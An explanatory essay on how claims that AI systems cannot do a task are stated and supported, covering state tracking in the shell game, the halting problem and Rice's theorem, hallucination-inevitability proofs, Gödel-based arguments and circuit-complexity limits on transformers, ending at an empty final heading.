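# What it takes to show that AI systems cannot do a task

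## What a claim of incapacity says

An incapacity claim is a statement that no system in a named class can do a named task, to a stated standard, within stated resources. People make such claims about artificial intelligence (AI) for different purposes. Mathematicians prove that no program solves certain problems on every input. Critics of language models argue that a machine cannot learn how the world works from text alone. An AI company may defend releasing a model by claiming that the model cannot help anyone build a weapon. All of them say "cannot", but their evidence ranges from a proof to a handful of failed attempts. Many also leave out which systems they mean, on which inputs, and with how much help.

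### Language models in outline

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes, for every token (a word or fragment of a word), the probability that it comes next. To write a reply, the program picks a probable token, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and one run of the text through all of them, called a forward pass, produces one token. A hard question passes through as many layers as an easy one. The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that the model can take in at once.

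Developers first set a network's weights by training it on an enormous body of text. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next in the text more probable. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Anyone with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples for one purpose.

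A model can also write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the steps work as notes. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) describes them as a temporary memory. With tool use, the model writes a command, such as a web search or a short program, and software around the model executes it and adds the result to the context window. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

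### The five parts of a claim

One claim of incapacity is "AI cannot follow a shell game". In this game, five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them. Somebody swaps two cups at a time, n times, and then asks where the ball is. If the ball starts at position 5 and the swaps are 1 with 3, 3 with 5, and 2 with 4, it ends at position 3. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses a version of this puzzle as a standard example of state tracking, which means keeping track of a situation as it changes step by step. The claim is neither true nor false until the speaker has settled five things.

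One part of a claim of incapacity is the class of systems it covers, which may be a single model, all transformers with a given number of layers, everything that learns from data, or every possible computer.

Anyone who claims that a system cannot do a task also has to specify the task and its inputs. Tracking three cups through five swaps is a different task from tracking five cups through ten thousand, and the task also changes if the swaps are shown on video instead of written in a list. The speaker also has to say whether the claim is about the hardest inputs or the ones that come up in practice.

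The third part is the standard of success, which might be "better than guessing", "right nine times in ten" or "right on every input". A system can meet the first two and still fail the third. How often guessing succeeds also depends on the task. A random guess finds the ball among five cups one time in five, but gives the full order of five distinct cups only one time in 120.

The resources a model is given can make a large difference to whether it can do a task. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, asked open models to track four boxes through up to 24 swaps. The largest, Qwen3-14B, was right almost every time when it wrote down the arrangement after each swap. When it had to answer immediately, it was right on 58 per cent of two-swap problems, and with four or more swaps it did no better than guessing among the 24 possible arrangements. So "Qwen3-14B cannot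 follow four boxes through eight swaps" is true or false depending on whether the model may write down the intermediate arrangements. Tools, repeated attempts, computing time and fine-tuning are also resources in this sense.

The last part of the claim is the period it covers, which can be today's models, those of the next two years, or all that anyone will ever build. The benchmark BIG-Bench Hard shows how quickly a claim without a date can become outdated. Its makers chose 23 tasks because language models had failed to beat the average human rater on them. Codex, an OpenAI model, then beat the raters on 17 of the 23 when prompted to write out its steps, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that by February 2025 the leading models scored near the maximum on the whole benchmark, and it introduces a harder one for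 that reason.

With the five parts in place, an incapacity claim has this general form:

*For every system s in class C, and every method of use m that costs no more than budget B, the success rate p(s, m) on task T stays below the threshold θ throughout the period.*

A method of use is everything people do with the system to get an answer, including the prompt, the permission to write steps, the tools and the number of attempts. The success rate is the share of correct answers on the inputs that T specifies. The standard in theorems is usually stricter, and a system succeeds only if it is right on every input of every length.

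### Why refuting is easier than establishing

The general form of the claim covers every system in the class and every method within the resource limits. One system that reaches the threshold with one such method is enough to refute it. The person who makes the claim therefore has much more to prove than the person who disputes it.

In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) made 100 short videos of three identical cups or face-down cards that change places five times. They showed them to a wide range of models that accept video, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and all of the models scored close to one in three, the rate expected from guessing. Liu and Lee then fine-tuned one of the models, Molmo2, to write out the target object's coordinates at half-second intervals before it answered. The fine-tuning used 300 text-only examples and took three minutes on one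 graphics processor. Molmo2's score rose to 91 per cent, which is too high to be luck. That result refutes the general claim that models of this kind cannot do the task, however many other models failed.

A weaker claim was still true, namely that the models Liu and Lee tried did not do the task with the prompts they used. A failure by a thirtieth or three-hundredth model would have added to the list, but the claim would still have covered only the models tested. Showing that no model of this kind can do the task requires an argument that also covers untried systems and methods. That argument might be a proof about the architecture, or a reason to think that the attempts so far would have revealed the ability if it existed.

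A success refutes the claim only if it meets the claim's terms, and sceptics are often right to be strict about this. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80 per cent on the shell-game clips in an older video benchmark, the Perception Test. Liu and Lee found that many of these clips had see-through or distinctive cups, so a single frame was enough to find the answer. On the 65 clips with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, the score fell to 31 per cent. The 80 per cent therefore does not refute the claim that the model cannot follow identical cups. A success also fails to refute the claim if it uses resources the claim excludes. The fine-tuned Molmo2's success does not refute the claim that Molmo2 cannot follow the cups *as released*, because that claim excludes the three minutes of training.

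A demonstration cannot refute a claim of incapacity in one case, when the standard is "right on every input of every length". No finite number of correct answers can show that a system meets that standard, so the person refuting the claim, like the person making it, needs a proof.

### Five statements about the same five cups

Statements that sound like stronger and weaker versions of the same idea can differ in class, resources and what would overturn them. The table lists five that people easily confuse when they talk about the cups.

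| Statement | Systems covered | Method of use | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model failed | One model | The prompts and settings of one test | An error in the test |
| Current models fail | Models available today | Whatever prompts, steps and tools the speaker allows | One current model that succeeds |
| No transformer can do it in one pass | Every transformer with a fixed number of layers | Immediate answer, no written steps | A proof that one such transformer is right for every n |
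| No system can learn it | Everything that learns from data | Any feasible training | One trained system that succeeds |
| No computer can do it | Every program | Unlimited time and memory | One correct program |

"This model failed" describes an event and is not, strictly speaking, a claim of incapacity. Rezaee and colleagues tested a smaller version in which three people swap what they hold. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the first ChatGPT generation, was always right before any swap, right 62 per cent of the time after one, and no better than the one-third expected from guessing after three. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, was right at least 90 per cent of the time through all ten swaps. It also tended to write longer replies to longer problems even when the prompt didn't ask for steps, so part of its lead may come from writing out intermediate steps.

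The claim that "current models fail" is well supported for long sequences. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a benchmark with up to 64,000 changes of state at four levels of difficulty. The five-cup problem belongs to the hardest level. Commercial Gemini, Claude and GPT models handled the two easier levels well, but on the two harder levels their accuracy dropped as the sequences grew, to near zero on the hardest problems. These results should not be extended to models with tools, because a model that is allowed to run code needs to write only a few correct lines. Whether it writes them has to be tested separately.

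The third statement, about one pass, rests on a theorem rather than on trials. Merrill and colleagues explain that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the five-object problem for swap sequences of every length, provided that a widely believed but unproven conjecture about the complexity of such problems holds. The theorem does not rule out solving the problem for ten swaps. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers on the task and found that the networks combine neighbouring swaps into blocks and then combine the blocks, so each further layer can roughly double the length that the network covers. A deep enough transformer can therefore do the task in one pass for any particular n. The theorem also does not explain every failure in one pass, since Xin's models failed with four boxes and the hardness result starts at five.

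The claim "No system can learn it" is about whether training can find weights that do the task, not whether such weights exist, and it is false for the cups. Merrill and colleagues trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads one item at a time and updates an internal state, on a close relative of the five-object problem. A single layer learned it at all the lengths they tried. But success depends heavily on how the training goes. *LTM* (2026), a paper on memory for robot-control models, tested models on six cups and 5 to 20 swaps. A model trained with the intermediate states got the final state exactly right 97.93 per cent of the time, while one trained only on final answers reached 2.40 per cent. The second model did badly even on its own training examples, so the problem may be the optimisation rather than a lack of information in the final answers. Someone who had run only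 the second experiment could have wrongly concluded that the task was unlearnable.

"No computer can do it" is false, because a simple program can track the ball. The program stores the ball's position and, at each swap, if that position is one of the two named, replaces it with the other. This procedure is correct for every n, which anyone can prove by going through the swaps one at a time. Refuting this claim does not affect the other four statements.

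### Five kinds of reason

The general form states a claim without giving a reason to believe it. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) distinguishes five types of argument for doubting that autoregressive language models, which produce text one token at a time, can generate language at a human level. Each type invokes a different kind of obstacle.

1. Uncomputable: no program of any sort can do the task. The physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof, belongs here when he makes it directly.
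2. Intractable: a program exists, but it would need an infeasible amount of computation. Guerzhoy's example is the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that human thought requires a solution to the "frame problem" (roughly, working out what an action leaves unchanged), which is intractable in general.
3. Unlearnable: the computation is feasible, but a language model cannot acquire it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy reads the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that such models lack a model of the world in this way.
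4. Not representable: the network lacks the capacity to do the task, however long the training. Guerzhoy puts the "stochastic parrots" comparison here, since it likens language models to n-gram models, which predict a word from the last few words and cannot add two arbitrary integers.
5. Category error: the task is not a computation in the first place, so no computation could amount to it.

Guerzhoy further divides the uncomputable and intractable types into arguments that a task *is* out of reach and arguments that it *may be*. The first kind requires a proof, whereas the second is a conjecture or an intuition, which is respectable if presented as such. In public debate, people often move from the second to the first without new evidence. Even the arguments that Guerzhoy can state precisely are, in his judgement, far from provable, usually because the science of human cognition is too undeveloped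 or because the known results concern worst-case inputs rather than typical ones.

His main finding is that surprisingly many sceptical arguments are about learnability, including several that sound like claims about what a machine could ever represent or compute. Sceptics who make these arguments in effect concede that some network could do the task, but deny that training on text will produce it. Even the most formal attempt to prove human-level AI out of reach, by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, is an argument about learnability, and Guerzhoy disputes that the proof establishes its headline claim.

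The finding depends partly on Guerzhoy's own rule for classifying arguments. When a critic denies that language models contain some mechanism, he files the argument under learnability by default, because sufficiently large neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. This is reasonable if the network can be any size, but less so for a transformer with a fixed number of layers that must answer immediately and handle inputs of unlimited length. The five cups point to a real limit on what such a transformer can represent. The finding is still useful, because if a critic's real point is about learning, a theorem about computability doesn't support it, and the thing to study is the amount and kind of training data. All five types are reasons of principle, so they don't include a record of failed tests, which without a further argument supports only the claim that current models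 fail.

### Claims about understanding

"Language models do not understand what they say" is probably the best-known claim in this area, but it doesn't include a task or a standard for success. Nobody can compare a success rate with a threshold until the speaker names a task that a system without understanding would fail.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made both kinds of claim in a 2020 paper. They argued that training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They also predicted that completing the prompt "Three plus five equals" would be beyond GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and "any pure LM". The prediction is about a specific task, and Guerzhoy notes that the success of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, counts against it. He classes the claim about meaning as a category-error argument, and correct sums are not evidence against it.

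The same sentence can make either kind of claim. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking and that ChatGPT is not. As Guerzhoy points out, this could mean that no language model will produce text that looks like the result of moral thinking, which judges could test by reading the text. It could also mean that only real moral thinking counts and that a language model does none, whatever it writes. The second claim is about what thinking is. It may be true, but a poor test score cannot support it, because a perfect score would not count against it.

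Some people use "understanding" to mean something between the two, that the system keeps an internal record of the situation instead of matching surface patterns. This can be tested, but not with a benchmark. Li and colleagues trained small classifiers to read the current arrangement of the objects from their networks' internal activity. They also overwrote parts of that activity to see whether the answer changed. By that standard, their networks did track the objects. However, some relied in part on a shortcut, whether the number of swaps so far was odd or even, and the mechanism a network used sometimes hurt its accuracy on long sequences.

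## Tasks that no computer can do on every input

Some tasks are ones that no program, including a language model, can do correctly on every input, even with unlimited time and memory. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program and input. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no program answers it correctly on every input.

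### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The proof relies on the fact that programs are text, so a program can take the text of any program as input, including its own. In modern terms, the proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose there is a perfect halting checker, H. It takes the text of any program P and any input x, and it always stops. It outputs "halts" if P stops on x and "runs forever" if P does not.
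2. Write a new program, D, that takes the text of a program P and uses H to check what P does with its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If H outputs "halts" for this case, D loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way.
4. H was supposed to be right on every input, so no such program exists.

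Mathematicians call this method diagonalisation. Imagine an endless table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, in the same order. The top left corner might look like this:

| | Text of P1 | Text of P2 | Text of P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | **halts** | runs forever | halts |
| P2 | halts | **halts** | runs forever |
| P3 | runs forever | halts | **runs forever** |
| D | runs forever | runs forever | halts |

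Each diagonal entry in the table shows what a program does when given its own text as input, and D does the opposite. D therefore differs from every row, and since the table has a row for every program, D is not a program. H is not a program either, because anyone who had H could write D in a few lines.

The halting theorem shows that no single program can always determine correctly whether any given program halts on a given input. For any one program and input, however, a correct checker exists. Either a program that always prints "halts" or one that always prints "runs forever" is right, even if nobody can tell which. A problem can be undecidable only if it has infinitely many inputs.

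*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a checker that always answers is wrong on infinitely many inputs. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a table of corrections would turn it into the perfect checker that Turing proved impossible.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the halting result to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. A property is semantic if it depends on what a program does (for instance, whether it always stops) and not on how its text looks (for instance, whether it contains a loop). For any such property, no program can correctly decide, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property.

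For example, no checker can determine, for every program, whether it ever prints "hello". If one could, then to find out whether a program P stops on an input x, we could write a new program that runs P on x with all printing switched off and then prints "hello". The new program prints "hello" exactly if P stops on x, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

### Checkers that may give no answer

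Programmers nevertheless use termination checkers, tools that try to prove that a program always stops. A simple one looks for a whole number that never falls below zero and gets smaller each time the program repeats a loop. In a countdown, the counter is such a number. If the checker finds one for every loop, the program must stop on every input. If it can't do this within its time limit, it outputs "don't know".

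It would output "don't know" for a famous short program. The program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. The program has stopped for every number anyone has tried, but nobody has proved that it always will.

Such a checker always finishes and need never be wrong, which Turing's theorem allows because the checker sometimes answers "don't know". A checker that gave that answer every time would also satisfy the theorem, but it would be useless. A checker's practical value depends on how many of the programs people actually write it can settle, and the theorem gives no information about that. Mohsin and colleagues list "Will this loop terminate?" among everyday questions that inherit the impossibility. This is an overstatement, because the theorem only rules out a checker that answers every such question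 correctly, and a checker can still answer many of them.

Restricting the inputs can also make the halting problem solvable. A program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many possible states, so it either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself forever. A checker with enough memory could always detect the repetition. But a program with only 1,000 bits of memory has 2^1000 possible states, so checking it could require an impractical amount of computation.

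*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of impossibility theorems, concludes that the results about deduction rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. This is correct if a single checker has to decide whether each possible program is safe. But a developer can still prove that a particular program is safe, or run only the programs that a checker has approved. The second policy also rejects some harmless programs.

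### Hallucination as a theorem

Diagonalisation also underlies a widely repeated claim about language models. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that nobody can completely eliminate hallucination, which is plausible but false output from a language model. Truth in ordinary language is hard to define formally, so they replace it with a function f that gives exactly one correct answer for every possible input text. A model learns from inputs paired with their correct answers. By their definition, it hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

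The proof starts with any set of models that a program can list, which may include every model whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. It arranges these models, at every stage of training, in one sequence h0, h1, h2 and so on, and all input texts in another, s0, s1, s2 and so on. It then defines a correct answer to each input: for s0, any text that differs from h0's output on s0; for s1, any text that differs from h1's output on s1; and so on. Every model in the sequence is therefore wrong on at least one input. More training does not help, because each stage of a model's training has its own place in the sequence.

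The result becomes stronger if the correct answer to each input differs from the outputs of all the models up to that point in the list. Then h5, for example, is wrong on s5 and every later input. For a model outside the list, Xu and colleagues apply the argument to that model alone and obtain an f that depends on it.

In both versions f is computable, which means that some program produces all the correct answers. Xu and colleagues have shown that no single training procedure learns every computable function from examples. Their proof uses the methods of computability theory, but the result is about learning and does not identify a task that no computer can do.

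The proof also gives no example of an ordinary fact that a model must get wrong, because it constructs f from the models' own outputs to contradict them. As Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* points out, a pocket calculator also hallucinates by this definition, since it cannot compute every computable function. In an email quoted in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, Xu and colleagues wrote that for any language model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". They argue that the formal world of computable functions is part of the real one. But a person who uses a model to draft letters may never ask it anything that resembles f. The paper's practical conclusion is narrower and covers models that learn only from input-output pairs and serve as general problem solvers.

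Xu and colleagues also exempt models that receive information about f other than through training examples, for instance from a database or a search engine. In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Wang, Shi and colleagues later extend the theorem to models that involve chance, and likewise treat retrieval as an "escape route". The exemption requires information about the particular f, such as a reference work that contains its answers. Web Directions takes it to cover tool use and code execution in general, but a model with a calculator attached is still a computable function, so the same construction produces an f that contradicts the combined system.

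A model that always abstains never hallucinates, but if it answers any question outside its training data, some choice of f makes that answer wrong.

The theorem does not establish how often a model is wrong. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger version of the result that every model errs on infinitely many inputs for some choice of correct answers. They then show that the probability of an error can still be as small as anyone likes, because an infinite set of inputs can be very improbable. Suppose users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is right on the first ten questions and wrong on all the others errs less than once in a thousand times on average.

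Suzuki and colleagues use a deliberately crude method to prove that training can achieve this for any set of correct answers. The model stores every question in its training data with the answer. It repeats the stored answer when it sees the same question again and outputs nothing for any other question. There are finitely many questions below any length, so with enough data the model will almost certainly have seen nearly all the short ones that people are likely to ask. Very long questions are rare enough to ignore.

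The proof assumes that the training answers are correct and that the training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions. It also requires an enormous amount of data. There are about 4 × 10^28 possible 20-character texts made from 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no method can succeed with much less data unless it makes further assumptions about the language.

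So their theorem does not provide a practical way to prevent hallucinations, but it does show that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors people encounter in practice, which must come from the data or the algorithm. Statistical accounts of hallucination address those causes directly, starting from what a model can learn from a finite sample of text.

Whether a small probability of error is good enough depends on who chooses the inputs. Suzuki and colleagues compare their result with data compression, where engineers routinely accept failures on a large set of improbable messages. An attacker looking for inputs that make a model fail does not draw them from the usual distribution, so a low average error rate offers little protection.

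### Gödel's theorem and human reasoning

Some philosophers have used related theorems to argue that people can do something that no computer can. The best-known argument comes from the philosopher John Lucas, who published it in 1961, and from Roger Penrose. It starts from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which is about formal systems. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove this statement". If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then F cannot prove G, so G is true.

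Lucas and Penrose argue that a machine that does mathematics follows some formal system F, so it can never prove the corresponding Gödel sentence G. A human mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning, they say, can see that G is true. They conclude that the mathematician can do something the machine cannot, and that the same argument works against any other machine.

The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and the usual formal systems can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, which is plausible for basic arithmetic. But the argument has to work even when the machine's system F matches the mathematician's own reasoning, and the mathematician would then have to certify that this reasoning is consistent.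 Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, describe it as a core objection that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound.

People also make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs, so the system that describes a real mathematician may be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to inconsistent systems. Critics have also constructed similar sentences about people, such as "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this does not show that their minds are of a superior kind.

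Panigrahy and Sharan prove a narrower result by making the missing premise explicit. They consider systems that may answer a question or abstain, and define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim.
- A group of people *trusts* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

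Their theorem is that no system can have all three. In the simplest case, the AI system A always finishes and uses no randomness, and its task is to determine whether programs always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that runs A on the program's own text. The program loops forever if A outputs "always stops", and it stops if A outputs anything else, including "don't know". An accurate A cannot output "always stops", because the program would then loop forever. The program therefore stops, and people who trust A can prove this in a few lines, although A cannot give the correct answer.

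People can complete the proof only because they take A's accuracy as a premise. Without that premise, they know only that the program stops if A is accurate, the same kind of conditional that causes trouble for Lucas and Penrose. A second AI system that takes the same premise can also conclude that the program stops, and Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people can outdo every AI system. Developers could train a successor to A that handles this program correctly, but the same method would then produce a new program that the successor could not handle correctly.

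The theorem depends heavily on the requirement that the system never makes a false claim. A system that is wrong once in a billion answers is not accurate in this sense, so the theorem does not rule out that it reasons at a human level. Today's language models regularly make mistakes, so they are not accurate either. The definition of human-level reasoning is just as strict, because failing to solve even one problem is enough to fall short of it. No individual mathematician would meet it, since each is unable to solve some problems that others have solved.

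Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version that tolerates some error. It covers systems that always finish and whose probabilities are roughly right, meaning that if the system outputs "halts" with probability p, the true probability that the program halts is within 0.25 of p. For any such system, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it. This standard of accuracy is much looser, but it must still hold for every program and every input, so this theorem also doesn't cover a system that is reliable on nearly all the programs it is given and badly wrong on a few strange ones.

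Another version applies to decidable problems, such as whether a program stops within T steps, which anyone can settle by running it for T steps. For any T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not stop within T steps. People who trust the system have a short proof of this, but the system must abstain unless it runs for almost T steps. The time hierarchy theorem, which shows that programs with more time can solve more problems, combines self-reference with a time limit in a similar way. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that all their results concern the worst case, and that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

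### An impossibility claim without a proof

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists more than forty impossibility results relevant to AI and records whether each has a proof. Undecidability and Rice's theorem have proofs, but the claim that AI is uncontrollable has only a non-rigorous one under "degenerate conditions", and the claim that AI is unexplainable has none. Brcic and Yampolskiy also find that some of the theorems are too specific to be useful or rest on unstated assumptions.

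Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make one of the broadest claims of this kind, that AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it operate inside a computer. They say that averaging over space and time loses essential information about a complex system, and that its behaviour depends on much more than its last few states. They conclude that no predictive model fits the data it produces.

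The computer scientist William Rapaport replied to the book's first edition, which has the same core argument, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes an epistemic "cannot", meaning that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems, from a logical one, meaning that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical version and cite the halting problem as an example, but they give no comparable proof. Their evidence is largely that existing methods fall short and that eminent physicists believe the necessary revolution in mathematics will not happen. Rapaport concludes that they have shown at most that the task is impossible in practice with current techniques.

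Rapaport also rejects the premise that human-level AI requires an exact model of the brain. Engineers build steam engines without a complete mathematical description of them, and people get by with very incomplete models of the world. A self-driving car that had fewer serious accidents than human drivers would be an improvement even if it still had some. In his view, a machine only has to perform within the range of human ability, and it may work differently from a brain.

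Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a mathematical argument when they write that even an approximate model will deviate exponentially from the real system. Rapaport takes this to mean that complete models would need an infeasible amount of computation, and replies that some cases of such problems can still be solved. A more natural reading is that small errors grow, as they do in weather forecasting. That would make it impossible to predict what a particular brain will do next month, but it would not prevent anyone from building an equally intelligent system, just as a simulation that diverges from the actual weather can still produce realistic weather.

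As part of the book's case, Landgrebe and Smith argue that conversation is too varied for anyone to collect adequate training data, so a neural network cannot learn to respond appropriately in every conversation. Rapaport points out that this argument applies only to AI built by statistical learning from examples. Even for that method, the claim is about what networks can learn, which researchers can test by training them.

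## What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can compute in one forward pass even with the best possible weights. Theorists work out this limit by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, an older and simpler model of computation.

### Circuits, size and depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, without loops, that computes an answer of 0 or 1 from a row of input bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that do not depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth corresponds to the time a computation takes on unlimited parallel hardware.

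Each circuit handles inputs of one length, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. Theorists classify problems by how these circuits grow with n. In the three classes that matter here, circuit size grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

- AC0 circuits have constant depth, meaning that the depth stays below a fixed limit for every n. They use NOT gates, and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs.
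- TC0 circuits also have constant depth, but they can use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 circuits can have a depth that grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, but each gate takes only a small, fixed number of inputs.

Parity, the question of whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones, shows how these circuit classes differ. An NC1 circuit can combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one remains, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 bits. A TC0 circuit needs only a few levels for any number of bits. It checks, for every odd number k, whether exactly k inputs are 1, and an OR gate combines the results. Theorists proved in the 1980s that no family of AC0 circuits can compute parity for every input length. TC0 circuits can still do a great deal with constant depth, including multiplication, division and sorting,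 as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen et al., 2025) points out.

Every problem in AC0 is also in TC0, and every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. TC0 is larger than AC0. Most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that TC0 might even contain every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

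Theorists usually require that one simple program can generate the circuits for all input lengths, a condition called uniformity. Without it, a circuit family could have the right answer for each length built in, and could even solve some undecidable problems.

### Why a transformer fits in TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that uniform TC0 circuits can do everything that a transformer with limited precision can do in one pass. A transformer stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The proof assumes that each vector takes up at most c log n bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. For a million tokens, this limit is about 20c bits, using base 2. That is enough to record a token's position, but not to pack a whole long text into one vector.

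In each layer, a mechanism called attention scores how relevant every token is to every other token. For each token, it then computes an average of the tokens' vectors, weighted by these scores. A small network transforms each token's result separately. A circuit can reproduce these operations.

1. A function of c log n bits has only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can contain a complete look-up table for it. The table has depth 3 and a size that grows only as a power of n.
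2. Look-up tables compute the scores for all pairs of tokens in parallel, also at depth 3.
3. The circuit adds up the n scores for each token. Majority gates make it possible to add n such numbers, with rounding, at some constant depth s.
4. Further look-up tables multiply each vector by its share of the total, at depth 3, and the circuit adds the n results, at depth s.
5. A last set of look-up tables, at depth 3, performs the transformation at each token.

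One layer therefore needs depth 9 + 2s, and a transformer with d layers needs 3 + (9 + 2s)d, where the 3 is for reading the input. For 32 layers this comes to 291 + 64s. Since neither d nor s grows with the length of the text, the circuits have constant depth.

The proof does not depend on the weights, so it covers every transformer of this kind, however it was trained. Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism. A transformer processes all the tokens of a text at once, which makes training on enormous amounts of text practical but allows few sequential steps. They speculate that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

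### Results that depend on attention and precision

The first proofs of this kind used a more restricted model. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied "hard" attention, in which each token takes information only from the token with the highest score. He proved that such transformers cannot compute parity, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had used in 1969 to show the limits of an earlier kind of network. Hahn also proved that these transformers cannot check whether two kinds of brackets are correctly nested, as in "([])" but not "([)]".

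Hahn fixes a small share of the input symbols, chosen so that in a long enough text they get the highest attention scores in the first layer. That layer then ignores nearly all the others. Hahn repeats this for each layer until the answer depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the text is. Changing one of the ignored bits changes the parity but not the network's answer, so the network must be wrong in one of the two cases.

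Hahn proved a weaker result for practical transformers, which use "soft" attention that averages over many tokens. Changing one symbol in a text of length n changes the final vector by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. As texts get longer, the network therefore assigns almost the same probabilities after an odd number of ones as after an even number. This limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy, because an answer with a probability of 50.01 per cent can still be correct. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) notes that two layers of soft attention are enough for both parity and nested brackets.

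Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey lists the limits that theorists have since proved for a single pass:

| Attention | Precision | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, one token at a time | Any | AC0 |
| Soft | A fixed number of bits | AC0 |
| Soft | Proportional to log n | TC0 |

Real models use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32 for each number, so strictly speaking the second row applies to them. Merrill and Sabharwal chose logarithmic precision because it lets the network compute more. With a fixed number of bits, a network cannot average evenly over a very long text. Any limit on the more capable network also applies to the less capable one.

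Some combinations of assumptions lead to much tighter limits. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with fixed precision and no information about token positions. These networks can only count how often each token occurs, up to some maximum. They can check that a text contains exactly five a's, but not that it contains more a's than b's. They could not follow the cups through even two swaps, because the order of the swaps matters. The result does not apply to the many models that receive position information.

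### Five cups and a thousand swaps

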